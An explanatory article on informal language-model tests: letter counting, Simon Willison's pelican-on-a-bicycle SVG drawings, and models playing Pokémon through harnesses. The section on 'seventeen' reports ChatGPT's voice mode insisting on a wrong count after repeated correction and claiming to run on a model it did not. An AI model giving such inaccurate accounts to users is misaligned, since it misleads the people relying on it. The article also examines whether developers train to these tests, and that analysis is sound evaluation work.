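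In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues tested the then-current ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models on misspelled and made-up words. The leading models could answer the standard question, but small changes still led to mistakes. An extra r and a stray bracket were enough to make Gemini fail. These were selected examples from a few attempts, so they don't show how often the models failed. The researchers also published screenshots from January 2026 that they consider evidence of explicit training on the question.

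On 28 April 2026, OpenAI's official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users immediately tried "cranberry", and one posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT found a single r. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 found two. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported that ChatGPT repeatedly answered one, and that people suspected the "strawberry" answer was hard-coded.

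A hard-coded answer would mean OpenAI had written a special rule for this question. Training to the test or contamination could explain the result equally well.

All of these explanations are more likely than broad training in letter counting. After Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a few thousand words, it miscounted the r's in fewer than 1% of new ones. A model with similar training should have counted the r's in "cranberry" correctly. Still, the evidence is only a handful of runs, and ChatGPT may not have used the same model or settings for all of them.

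### Three e's in "seventeen"

Husk returned to "seventeen" on 13 September 2026 in a video that soon went viral. Landymore (2026) describes it in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. ChatGPT's voice mode first tells Husk that it runs on GPT-6, which it calls "pretty much" the smartest model available. When Husk asks how many e's there are in "seventeen", ChatGPT spells the word correctly but miscounts the e's as three.

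There are four. Husk points this out several times, but ChatGPT keeps spelling the word and saying three. When ChatGPT finally seems to concede, Husk asks whether it agrees, and it replies that the number is still three.

An OpenAI employee then explained that GPT-6 had not produced the answer. ChatGPT's voice mode was still running on GPT-Live-1, the voice model from July, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections wouldn't trigger a handoff, and the employee conceded this was a "good point".

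The explanation is convenient for OpenAI, but it fits the earlier evidence. GPT-Live-1 had failed the same question on its launch day, answering two. The stronger model behind it was then GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*.

The video therefore doesn't show how well GPT-6 counts letters. A viewer could hardly have known that, because the product itself had identified the model as GPT-6. A model can't reliably identify its own version unless its training or instructions include that information, so asking it doesn't establish which model answered.

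OpenAI's publicity made the confusion more likely. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) said at launch that the voice models would route questions to the company's best models. OpenAI's announcement is narrower and mentions questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. Counting the e's in a short word seems to need none of these, so the voice model probably treated the question as easy and answered without routing it.

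The failure still counts against ChatGPT's voice mode, because Husk was using that mode. Landymore makes this point too, asking how many users know that a product may send their questions to a weaker model.

### Letter counting in late 2026

Most current models answer the strawberry question correctly, as Dellinger noted in July 2026. This is weak evidence that they can count letters in general, because the answer is widely known. The large letter-counting studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date.

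Current reasoning models should count letters correctly in nearly every ordinary word when they can reason before answering. GPT-4o could already do this in 2024 when it wrote out the steps, and reasoning models write such steps without being prompted to. OpenAI said o1 had learned to recognize and correct its mistakes, which ChatGPT had failed to do in the viral conversations.

*SubTokenTest* (2026) measures how well models handle the characters inside tokens in practical tasks. Small models did poorly. Reasoning models scored higher as they wrote more steps, but beyond a certain point their scores fell.

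Voice products are harder to judge because their results depend on the developer's setup. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, companies that build on the voice model can have it delegate reasoning to GPT-6 Astra or to another company's model. Two products that use GPT-Live-1 could therefore give different answers about "seventeen", depending on whether the voice model delegates the question and to which model.

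## Drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and whether developers trained for it, 2024 to 2026

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, introduced the best-known drawing test in October 2024 in *Pelicans on a bicycle*. He gave 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". Unlike the strawberry test, which a model can pass by memorizing the word "three", this test has no fixed answer to memorize.

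SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is an image format that describes a picture as a list of shapes written in code. One line might draw a circle with a radius of 50 units, centred 100 units from the left edge and 200 from the top. A model that produces only text can write this code, and a web browser can display it as a picture.

The model has to choose numbers that fit together. If one wheel is centred at (100, 200) and the other at (300, 200), the frame must reach both points, the pedals belong between them, and the pelican's feet must rest on the pedals. The model normally does this without seeing the rendered image.

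Willison chose the subject partly because he likes pelicans and partly because he was fairly sure that models had no existing SVG files of a pelican on a bicycle to learn from. In a June 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he added that bicycles are hard to draw because most people can't remember how the triangles of the frame fit together. Pelicans are also hard to draw, and they are the wrong shape to ride a bicycle.

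### Judging by eye

The test has no scoring rule. Willison posts each picture with comments on details such as whether the frame is the right shape, whether the pelican has a leg on each side of it, and whether the bill has a pouch. In 2024, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, ridden by a grey oval with a beak like a banana. In mid-2025, Willison (2025) compared a pelican by Google's small Gemma 3n to a grey pig floating above a rail cart. A less compressed copy of the same model drew a better one, but when Willison showed it the drawing, it described a molecular structure.

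For the June 2025 talk, Willison had about 30 pelicans to rank and automated the judging. GPT-4.1 Mini, a cheap OpenAI model, picked the better drawing in 500 side-by-side comparisons, which cost 18 cents, and a chess-style rating system turned its choices into a ranking. More comparisons would have added little, because 30 drawings make only 435 different pairs and a model that got lucky with its one drawing would have kept winning.

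### What a model needs in order to draw one

Anthropic researchers Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied what happens inside a model when it processes a drawing in code. They looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. One feature was active for descriptions of eyes in several languages and for the eyes of a face in unlabelled SVG code. A small circle activated it only when the code had already drawn a larger circle that could be a face. They also tried Willison's pelican and found features for "bike", "wheels", "feet" and "tail" active over the matching lines of code.

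This is evidence that models can interpret such a drawing, but not that they can produce one. Tarng and colleagues studied production in a simpler experiment. When they suppressed a "smile" feature while Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model drew a face, the model drew a frown, and when they strengthened a "cat" feature, it added ears and whiskers. They presented all these results as preliminary and left open whether a model pictures a scene before drawing it.

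Letting models see their drawings helps little. Robert Glaser had several models look at their pelican and redraw it repeatedly, with each model deciding when to stop. Most adjusted details but kept the original composition, according to *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription and a new pelican* (Willison, 2025). Willison had seen little improvement in a similar experiment of his own.

To draw a good pelican on a bicycle, a model must know what the parts look like, arrange them so that they connect, and write working code. These abilities are useful for other tasks, so the test may plausibly track general ability. *SVGenius* (2025), a formal benchmark with 2,377 queries about understanding, editing and generating SVG, offers some indirect support. Across 22 models, training for reasoning helped more than size alone, and every model did worse as complexity increased.

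### Does a better pelican mean a better model?

In his review of 2025, Willison wrote that models that drew the pelican better also appeared to be better overall. He had no explanation for the correlation and gave no coefficient.

The evidence is weak because it is one person's impression of the pictures, and he knew which model had drawn each one. Models also improved at almost everything during this period, so the drawings would have improved alongside most other abilities, even unrelated ones.

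Comparing models released at about the same time avoids this problem, and the link then looks much weaker. Of five leading models from autumn 2025, Willison thought that Gemini 3 had drawn the best pelican, but that most practitioners considered Claude Opus 4.5 the best model. In April 2026, he published a post titled *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*. He preferred its drawing to that of Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable model released the same day, which got the bicycle frame wrong.

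Willison concluded in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

### Would cheating show?

By then developers had known about the pelican for at least a year. It appeared for a split second in Google's I/O keynote in May 2025, and that August OpenAI filmed Willison talking about it for a GPT-5 launch video. Castillo (2026) notes in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that Willison's results are often among the most upvoted comments when people discuss a new model on the forum Hacker News. Developers therefore had a reason to want their models to draw the pelican well, and readers kept asking how Willison knew that developers weren't training for it.

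Willison replied in November 2025 with *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*. His main argument was that a developer would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and notably worse results would reveal the training. He added that even the best models' pelicans still looked awful, and joked that his real plan was to trick companies into cheating until he got a great one. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had denied the charge, writing "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that the company doesn't keep adjusting its models to improve such drawings.

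The argument rules out only narrow training, because a developer could train on many animals and vehicles, which would improve the variations too. The Hacker News user OtherShrezzing expected that data suppliers already sell private collections of well-drawn animals on vehicles for this purpose. That is speculation, but Google has openly worked on SVG drawing in general.

When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it advertised the model's improved SVG animation. Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, which Willison (2026) described in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The video also showed a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Willison had planned to use variations like these as a check. In October, Willison (2026) wrote that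 he knew of no developer other than Google whose staff had invested in SVG specifically.

People use SVG for icons and diagrams, so it is legitimate for developers to improve how models draw in it. But this makes the pelican a weaker sign of general ability, because a model can now draw well simply because its developer worked on drawing.

Other developers kept showing pelicans. One appears in OpenAI's September 2026 video *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers*. In November, Google demonstrated Gemini 4 Carbon with a game in which a pelican rides a Google bicycle around the company's campus.

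Willison's check has given mixed results. GLM-5.1, from a Chinese developer, drew him a competent pelican and then an opossum on an e-scooter that was far better than any other model he tried had managed. But when Topfi, another Hacker News user, asked for a sloth on a skateboard from the Qwen model that had beaten Opus 4.7, the result was barely recognizable. A few selected drawings can't settle whether developers trained for the pelican, because any model will draw some subjects better than others.

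### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In July 2026, Dylan Castillo ran the check systematically by pairing eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with each of six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Four of the models came from American companies (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max).

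Castillo changed little of Willison's wording besides the animal and vehicle, and requested the same reasoning effort from every model. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and the drawing's score was the average of the three ratings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recorded which way the animal faced and what else was in the scene.

Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. The low rank doesn't rule out training, because the combination may be hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle drawings, and a skateboard has far fewer parts to get wrong.

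Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for difficulty. It estimates how hard each combination is from all seven models' scores, and how well each model draws overall, then checks whether a model does better than expected on pelicans, on bicycles, or on the two together. For example, if pelicans on bicycles average 3.5 points and one model usually scores 0.3 points above the others, its pelicans on bicycles should score about 3.8, and a score of 4.8 would be suspicious.

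No model was detectably better at pelicans than expected, with estimates between −0.11 and +0.14 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash did 0.27 points better than expected on bicycles, a difference that chance would match or exceed about 2% of the time. But Castillo ran 21 of these tests, three per model, and at the usual 5% threshold about one should give a false positive. GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage on the exact combination, a pelican on a bicycle, at 0.35 points, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time.

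Some people had suspected that models always drew the pelican facing right because they were reproducing a memorized picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles did face right, and no other combination of animal and vehicle always faced the same way. However, 81% of all animals on bicycles faced right, as did 78% of all pelicans and 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters. If the true rate for pelicans on bicycles were 95%, 21 in a row would face right about a third of the time. The details in the pelican scenes were not unusually fixed either, since other scenes also repeated details. Every flamingo on a boat had a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

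Willison (2026) called this work excellent and far more diligent than his own spot checks. It is good evidence against the crudest form of cheating, in which one developer's model draws a superb pelican on a bicycle but draws everything else poorly.

Castillo's experiment can't rule out subtler kinds of training. Castillo acknowledges that training on SVG drawing in general, or on animals riding vehicles, would raise all 48 scores together and be indistinguishable from general drawing skill. The estimates also have an average margin of error of about 0.6 points, so a modest boost could go unnoticed. The experiment cost about $80, which limited it to three drawings per combination and a single judge, whose consistency Castillo did not check.

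Training by all seven developers would also be hard to detect. The regression estimates the difficulty of the pelican on a bicycle from the same models that are under suspicion. If all seven developers had trained for it about equally, the combination would look easier than it is, and no model would stand out. The rank of 42nd makes a large shared boost unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one, because nobody knows where the combination would have ranked without it.

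### The pelican in late 2026

In November 2025, Willison found the prompt "a little bit too basic" and wrote a harder one, requesting a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, visibly pedalling a bicycle with spokes and a correct frame. None of the first three models he tried got the plumage right. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think drew a bird with an enormous red pouch. The model described the bird as resembling a mix between a pelican and a frigatebird.

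The simple prompt can still show progress from one generation to the next. In September, *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* compared GPT-6 Astra with the GPT-5.6 models at every reasoning level. Willison preferred Astra's lowest-level drawing, which cost 9.55 cents, to any that GPT-5.6 Sol produced. But below its highest level, Astra didn't reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the frame.

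The test is less useful for ranking the newest models. The table compares three of Google's Gemini 4 models, using the overall Artificial Analysis scores that Google published in November and the drawings Willison got at the "high" reasoning level.

| Model | Overall score | Willison's order of the pelicans | Cost of the drawing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1 | 20.3 cents | 4 min 11 s |
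| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 2 | 14.6 cents | 1 min 11 s |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 54 | 3 | 4.0 cents | 19 s |

The weakest model drew the plainest pelicans, but Carbon drew better ones than Neon despite a slightly lower overall score. All the drawings showed a recognizable pelican on a bicycle, so their ranking depends on details such as fenders and a fish in the basket.

Results for other developers' models fit even less well. Willison (2026) found the pelicans by Meta's Muse Ember comparable to those by Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much, and Ember's drawings didn't consistently improve with more reasoning. At its highest reasoning level, Claude Fable 5.2 used up 128,000 tokens on thinking and returned no drawing, although Artificial Analysis ranked it first overall.

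Willison now also asks some new models to animate Yonkers, a city next to New York, standing up as a giant robot and stomping around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn, based on real map data. He thought GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol turned the city into a robot less convincingly than Fable 5.2 and Carbon did.

Willison has also used the prompt to guess who made unnamed preview models, since each family of models has a recognizable drawing style. Claire Vo, who runs a product called ChatPRD, noticed requests for pelicans on bicycles among the prompts from people abusing its free trials to get or resell access to AI. Willison presumes they wanted to find out which model the product runs on.

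## Language models playing Pokémon on live streams, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025 Claude began playing *Pokémon Red* on the streaming site Twitch. Gemini soon followed on another channel with *Pokémon Blue*, an almost identical game. Unlike drawing a pelican, which a model does in a single answer, finishing a Pokémon game takes thousands of choices, and an early mistake can still cause trouble days later.

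A language model can't press buttons by itself, and it loses whatever is no longer in its context window. Each of the two streams therefore used a harness, the software around a model that feeds it information, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. Viewers treated the streams as a race, but the harnesses were quite different, so it was hard to tell whether a result was due to the model or its harness.

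### How the streams began

Claude Plays Pokémon was only partly a hobby project, because its creator, David Hershey, works for Anthropic. He helps customers build agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he began the project on the side around June 2024 to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. Part of the inspiration was Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which 1.16 million people tried to beat *Pokémon Red* together in 2014. Anthropic used the game to promote Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

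Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, created Gemini Plays Pokémon. On the project's information page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), Zhang wrote that Claude's framework had many shortcomings and that the aim was to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. Zhang therefore gave Gemini extra help on purpose. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, but Google employees promoted Gemini's progress.

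### Why Pokémon

In *Red* and *Blue* (1996), the player walks around a fictional region, catches creatures, trains them to fight, and wins eight badges by beating gym leaders. The player then crosses a cave called Victory Road and has to beat five strong trainers in a row, the Elite Four and the champion.

The models of 2025 handled battles fairly well. They had more trouble with navigation, which required recognizing doors and stairs in coarse graphics, finding a way through mazes, and remembering where a locked door was days after seeing it. Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, put understanding the pixels first among the challenges. The game waits for the player, so a slow model can reason at length without being penalized.

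Many viewers knew the game from childhood and could see at once when a model was lost. The badges also made progress easy to follow. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the interest to the game's name, nostalgia and the original race between the models. Other games that people tried were arguably better tests but drew far less attention. The game also let developers publicly demonstrate the long, independent work they wanted to sell.

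### One turn of play

Zhang's page describes how a turn worked in June 2025. The harness takes a screenshot, draws a grid over it, and reads data from the game's memory, including the player's position, the state of the team and details of the map. It sends all this to Gemini, which either chooses a button or first calls a helper agent for a plan. The harness finds the button in Gemini's reply, presses it, waits for the game to update, and takes the next screenshot.

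The data from memory can make the game much easier. Suppose the player is at column 4, row 6, and the data lists a door at column 4, row 3. Gemini can then answer "up" without recognizing the door in the picture, while a model that gets only the picture has to find the door first.

About every 100 actions, the harness replaced the older messages with a summary, and Gemini lost anything the summary left out. Claude could also keep notes in files, but it didn't always maintain them. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, Claude Opus 4.6 once noted what a floor switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files.

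Keeping the whole history would not necessarily have helped. According to Google's report on Gemini 2.5, quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even though Gemini models had near-perfect needle-in-a-haystack scores at much greater lengths.

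### Two harnesses side by side

The table shows the two harnesses as they were in roughly the first half of 2025. It draws on Zhang's page and a comparison in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026).

| | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with coordinates, and different colours for walkable and blocked tiles | Screenshot with a grid |
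| Data from the game's memory | Location, walkable tiles, state of the team | Position, state of the team, objects, properties of each tile |
| Text labels | Few | Detailed |
| Map | Only what is on the screen | Minimap of everywhere explored, supplied as text |
| Getting around | Tool that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | Gemini's own directions, or a route from a "Pathfinder" agent |
| Memory | Summaries and files of notes | Summaries; a notepad and map markers came later |
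| Boulder puzzles | No special help | "Boulder Puzzle Strategist" agent |
| Critic | A second copy of Claude | A second copy of Gemini, every 25 turns |

The labels and the minimap gave Gemini a considerable advantage because both models were poor at reading the screen. Claude's navigation tool only reached visible tiles, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a wall that continued past the edge of the screen. Gemini's Pathfinder could plan a route across a whole map that Gemini had already explored.

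The helper agents were copies of Gemini with their own instructions. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* points out that Gemini decided when to call them, which suggests it could at least tell routine situations from difficult ones.

Zhang argued that the minimap wasn't cheating, because people build a mental map as they play and language models could not yet do so. The minimap was a reasonable way to help a model finish the game, but with it, viewers could no longer tell by watching whether Gemini could keep track of where it had been.

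### The main runs

The best-known runs used four games and counted progress in hours, actions, steps or turns.

| When | Model and game | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red* | Claude's | A small part of the game in 35,000 actions; a run on the stream was still unfinished after about 215,000 |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* | Gemini's, changed during the run | Finished in over 800 hours |
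| From May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, second run | Gemini's, from the first run | Finished in 406 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, *Red* | A third one, with map data, a notepad and a minimap the model built itself | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, *Crystal* | Gemini's, with tools the model wrote itself | Finished in 24,178 turns |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, *Red* | Claude's | Reached Victory Road after about 200,000 steps |
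| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, *Red* | Claude's | Reached Victory Road after about 30,000 steps |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, *Red* | Claude's, with new image tools | Finished |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | Minimal, images only | Finished |

Published times for Gemini to finish *Blue* differ by a factor of two. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* gives more than 800 hours, and Karten, Grigsby and colleagues give 406. Both can be right, because Gemini played the game twice. The first run was still unfinished after about 485 hours in mid-April 2025, so 406 hours must be the time for the second run, which Zhang started on 22 May.

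*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini went on to beat *Yellow Legacy*, a fan-made version of the game, on hard mode in August 2025 and *Crystal* in November. According to the abstract, Gemini completed *Crystal* "without a lost battle", but the main text limits this claim to battles at the end of the game.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro raced through *Pokémon Crystal*, playing at the same time in the same harness, according to Zhang's *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. This makes the race the best-controlled comparison from any of the streams. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final boss, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*.

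Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro Beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 Turns* reports instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro also finished, after 42,108 turns. Both accounts can be true only if the older model kept playing after the race and sped up a great deal. The newer model was far ahead in both accounts, but each model had only one run, so the exact margin means little.

#### Claude's long road to the end of *Red*

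Claude took more than a year to finish the game, and the LessWrong post describes what slowed it down. Opus 4.5 needed 29,000 steps to reach an office building called Silph Co., then over 50,000 more to get through it. The key it needed was on the floor, but Opus 4.5 rarely noticed it and dismissed it as irrelevant when it did. A mansion later in the game took 112,000 steps. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 total steps, then stayed there for months.

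To cross Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. The post says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not see the switches and that Opus 4.7 finished the game mainly because it could. A commenter who had followed the stream disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 had often described the switch as a distinct tile and had sometimes guessed what it was, but usually dismissed it as an item or floor decoration. If the commenter is right, the failure was at least partly in reasoning rather than vision.

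By then, Gemini had finished *Blue* with a harness about as sparse as Claude's. The harness had no minimap or ready-made helper agents, although Gemini could write its own programs to find routes.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the run on *FireRed*, a later remake of *Red*. Earlier Claude models had struggled with that game even with extra tools. Fable 5 finished it from images alone, so neither walkable tiles from the game's memory nor a text map can explain the result. This is the strongest evidence from any of these runs that the models themselves had improved. Anthropic did not publish the run's duration or the number of attempts.

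### Three models on Claude's basic harness

One way to separate the effects of the model and the harness is to run several models on the same harness. An anonymous researcher tried this in spring 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and described the results in *Research Notes*. The researcher started with a basic version of the Claude harness that Hershey had published.

All three models had trouble with the first room, a bedroom with a staircase in one corner. They usually mistook the bed or a plant for the stairs, walked to it, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real ones. Only o3 went straight to the staircase, on one of several tries.

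The researcher kept adding aids for the models. Coloured tiles showed where the player could walk, but the models still tried to walk through the red ones, which marked blocked squares. A text tag gave the current location, but the models sometimes produced arguments that it was wrong. Labels that a model could pin to the map helped a little, but an incorrect label could distract it for hundreds of actions. Advice to use depth-first search, which means exploring one branch of a maze to the end before trying the next, noticeably improved Claude's play in a forest maze. A critic that stepped in when the model seemed stuck helped on balance, although it occasionally repeated the playing model's mistakes.

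Claude had the worst vision of the models but was the best at noticing when something it had written earlier was nonsense. Gemini's vision was somewhat better. At its best, o3 played the opening almost perfectly, but it stuck to its mistakes. In one run, it mistook something for a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and kept believing this for 800 actions, which cost about $100.

The researcher was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude on the same harness. Players have to cut down a particular tree to leave Cerulean City, and Claude could not tell it apart from the ordinary trees around it. That failure alone might explain Gemini's lead on the streams.

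These notes describe informal runs and include no table of results. The harness changed throughout, and even the shared version differed slightly between models. Gemini needed its text joined into one block before it reliably processed the image, and o3 did badly until the researcher moved the game information to a different part of the prompt. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, which accompanies the published code, lists further tools that helped only somewhat, including automatic walking to any known place on the map.

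### Why the records don't rank the models

The streams had no shared definition of a step, so GPT-5's 6,470 steps cannot be compared directly with the 30,000 that Opus 4.6 needed just to reach Victory Road. A walk across a room that takes ten button presses counts as one step if the harness lets the model queue all ten, but as ten steps if it allows only one press at a time. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences than earlier Claude models, and one commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

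Elapsed hours are no better a measure. The streams paused the game while the model was reasoning, so elapsed time depended mostly on how fast the developer's servers produced text.

*Continual Harness* shows how much the harness can affect results when the model stays the same. Karten and colleagues had three sizes of Google's Gemini 3 play *Pokémon Emerald* for 24 hours. The minimal harness supplied screenshots, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. In self-revising versions, the model also rewrote its own instructions, notes and tools as it played. For the largest model, Pro, self-revision raised the share of milestones reached only from 98% to 100%, but cut the median cost from $215 to $130. The smallest, Flash-Lite, reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal harness and only 3% to 13% with the self-revising versions. A more elaborate harness can therefore make a weak model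 perform worse, and a ranking made with one harness may not hold with another.

#### Help during the run

Zhang kept improving the Gemini harness during the first run. In mid-April 2025 Gemini was stuck in a maze in the Rocket Hideout, an enemy base, and got through after Zhang added the Pathfinder. Zhang added the boulder agent for Victory Road. Zhang said the changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and were never specific hints, with one exception. Zhang told Gemini that it needed to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, a requirement Zhang attributed to a bug in the game.

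To address this problem in the second run, Zhang wiped Gemini's memory, left the prompts and tools unchanged, and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck. Finishing under those rules is much better evidence that the system could play by itself. But Zhang had developed the tools while watching Gemini fail at the same obstacles, so the run doesn't show how well they would work on an unfamiliar game.

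Claude's harness changed too, mostly between runs. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots. He had earlier removed some help, including the critic and some general advice. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that this stream is still the best test of progress in the underlying models because other streams give their models much more help. That argument is fair for comparing Claude models over a year, but the harness changes make small differences between successive versions hard to interpret.

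#### Luck

A full run took weeks, so almost every record comes from a single attempt. Earlier Claude models often lost progress by using an ability called Dig to escape from a cave when they got confused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more than 100 times in the Mt. Moon cave. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, it happened to have no creature that could learn it, and it later threw the item away to save space. Commenters disagreed about whether Dig would have ended the run or only wasted time.

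### Remembered walkthroughs

*Pokémon Red* is a poor test of exploration for a model trained on text about it. The LessWrong post reports that Claude and Gemini routinely mentioned facts about the game before encountering them in play. It also gives a different explanation for Gemini's early lead, which is that Gemini had memorized the way out of Cerulean City, past a tree on the east side. Whether Gemini saw the tree or remembered it, this one obstacle accounts for much of the gap between the streams.

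Fable 5's image-only run has the same weakness. The blogger Qingze Hu repeated the set-up and read the model's reasoning. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu reports that Fable 5 wrote down which town to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect, 141 turns before it received the item, "Oak's Parcel". It also recognized a minor trainer from his opening line and tried to recall his team.

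Hu (2026) found in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model knew that game's region just as well. The run covered 2,000 turns in just over seven hours and cost $93.87. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu describes a fairer test that used the same model and harness on a Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game. Hu chose the game because Fable 5 could not recite its map, so the model could rely less on memory, as when an altered river-crossing puzzle is given a new story.

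A model can know the walkthrough and still play badly. All three models in *Research Notes* knew that the player meets Professor Oak in the grass north of the first town, but they mistook his assistant for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the game through that conversation. Memorized knowledge therefore distorts the game most as a test of whether a model can work out where to go next, and less as a test of whether it can carry out a plan.

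### The PokéAgent Challenge

The PokéAgent Challenge was meant to replace live streams, whose results could not be compared, with a common test. It was a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, with separate tracks for exploring and battling. More than 100 teams took part.

In the exploration track, players had to reach and defeat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald* as fast as possible, passing 15 fixed milestones on the way. The game kept running while a model was reasoning, so slow models lost time. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished.

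| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 18 min |
| Heatz (winning team) | Scripts written by a language model, then trained into a small network | 40 min |
| Average human | | 1 h 22 min |
| anthonys (best team relying on a language model alone) | Language model with a route-finding tool | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Organizers' harness | 2 h 24 min on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Organizers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

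Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, although both used the same harness and covered only a small part of the game. Differences of that size on the streams could easily have been luck. Results also depended on the measure used. A team called Deepest came fifth by time but needed only 649 steps, compared with 1,608 for Heatz.

Karten and colleagues report that without a harness, leading models made essentially no progress in *Emerald*. Two months later, *Continual Harness* reported that Gemini's largest model reached 98% of the milestones with a "minimal" harness. That harness included a text map of the surroundings, which could explain much of the difference, so it matters what counts as minimal.

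The battling track used Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator in which two players fight with teams they have built. Each player chooses from about nine actions a turn without knowing the opponent's full team, and chance affects the outcome. The best entries used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for winning, or searched possible future moves. None of the top participants relied on a language model's reasoning.

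When the language models played each other, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimated 91% chance of beating a random opponent from the pool, GPT-5.2 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 70%. The harness made a large difference here too. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 13% with the standard harness, but 42% with one that searched several moves ahead. A Gemma 3 model with 12 times as many parameters scored 37% with the standard harness.

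#### Are battles unrelated to other benchmarks?

Karten and colleagues compared the battle scores of 16 of the models with their results on 49 standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly rank models in similar ways, so two underlying numbers per model account for 91% of the variation in benchmark scores, but they account for only 27% of the variation in battle scores. The researchers concluded that battling is almost unrelated ("nearly orthogonal") to standard benchmarks.

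Their own correlations are too high for that description. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, the average strength was 0.45 and the highest was 0.77. With 16 models, chance alone would give an average of about 0.2. The highest of 49 correlations is partly luck, but the average suggests a moderate relationship.

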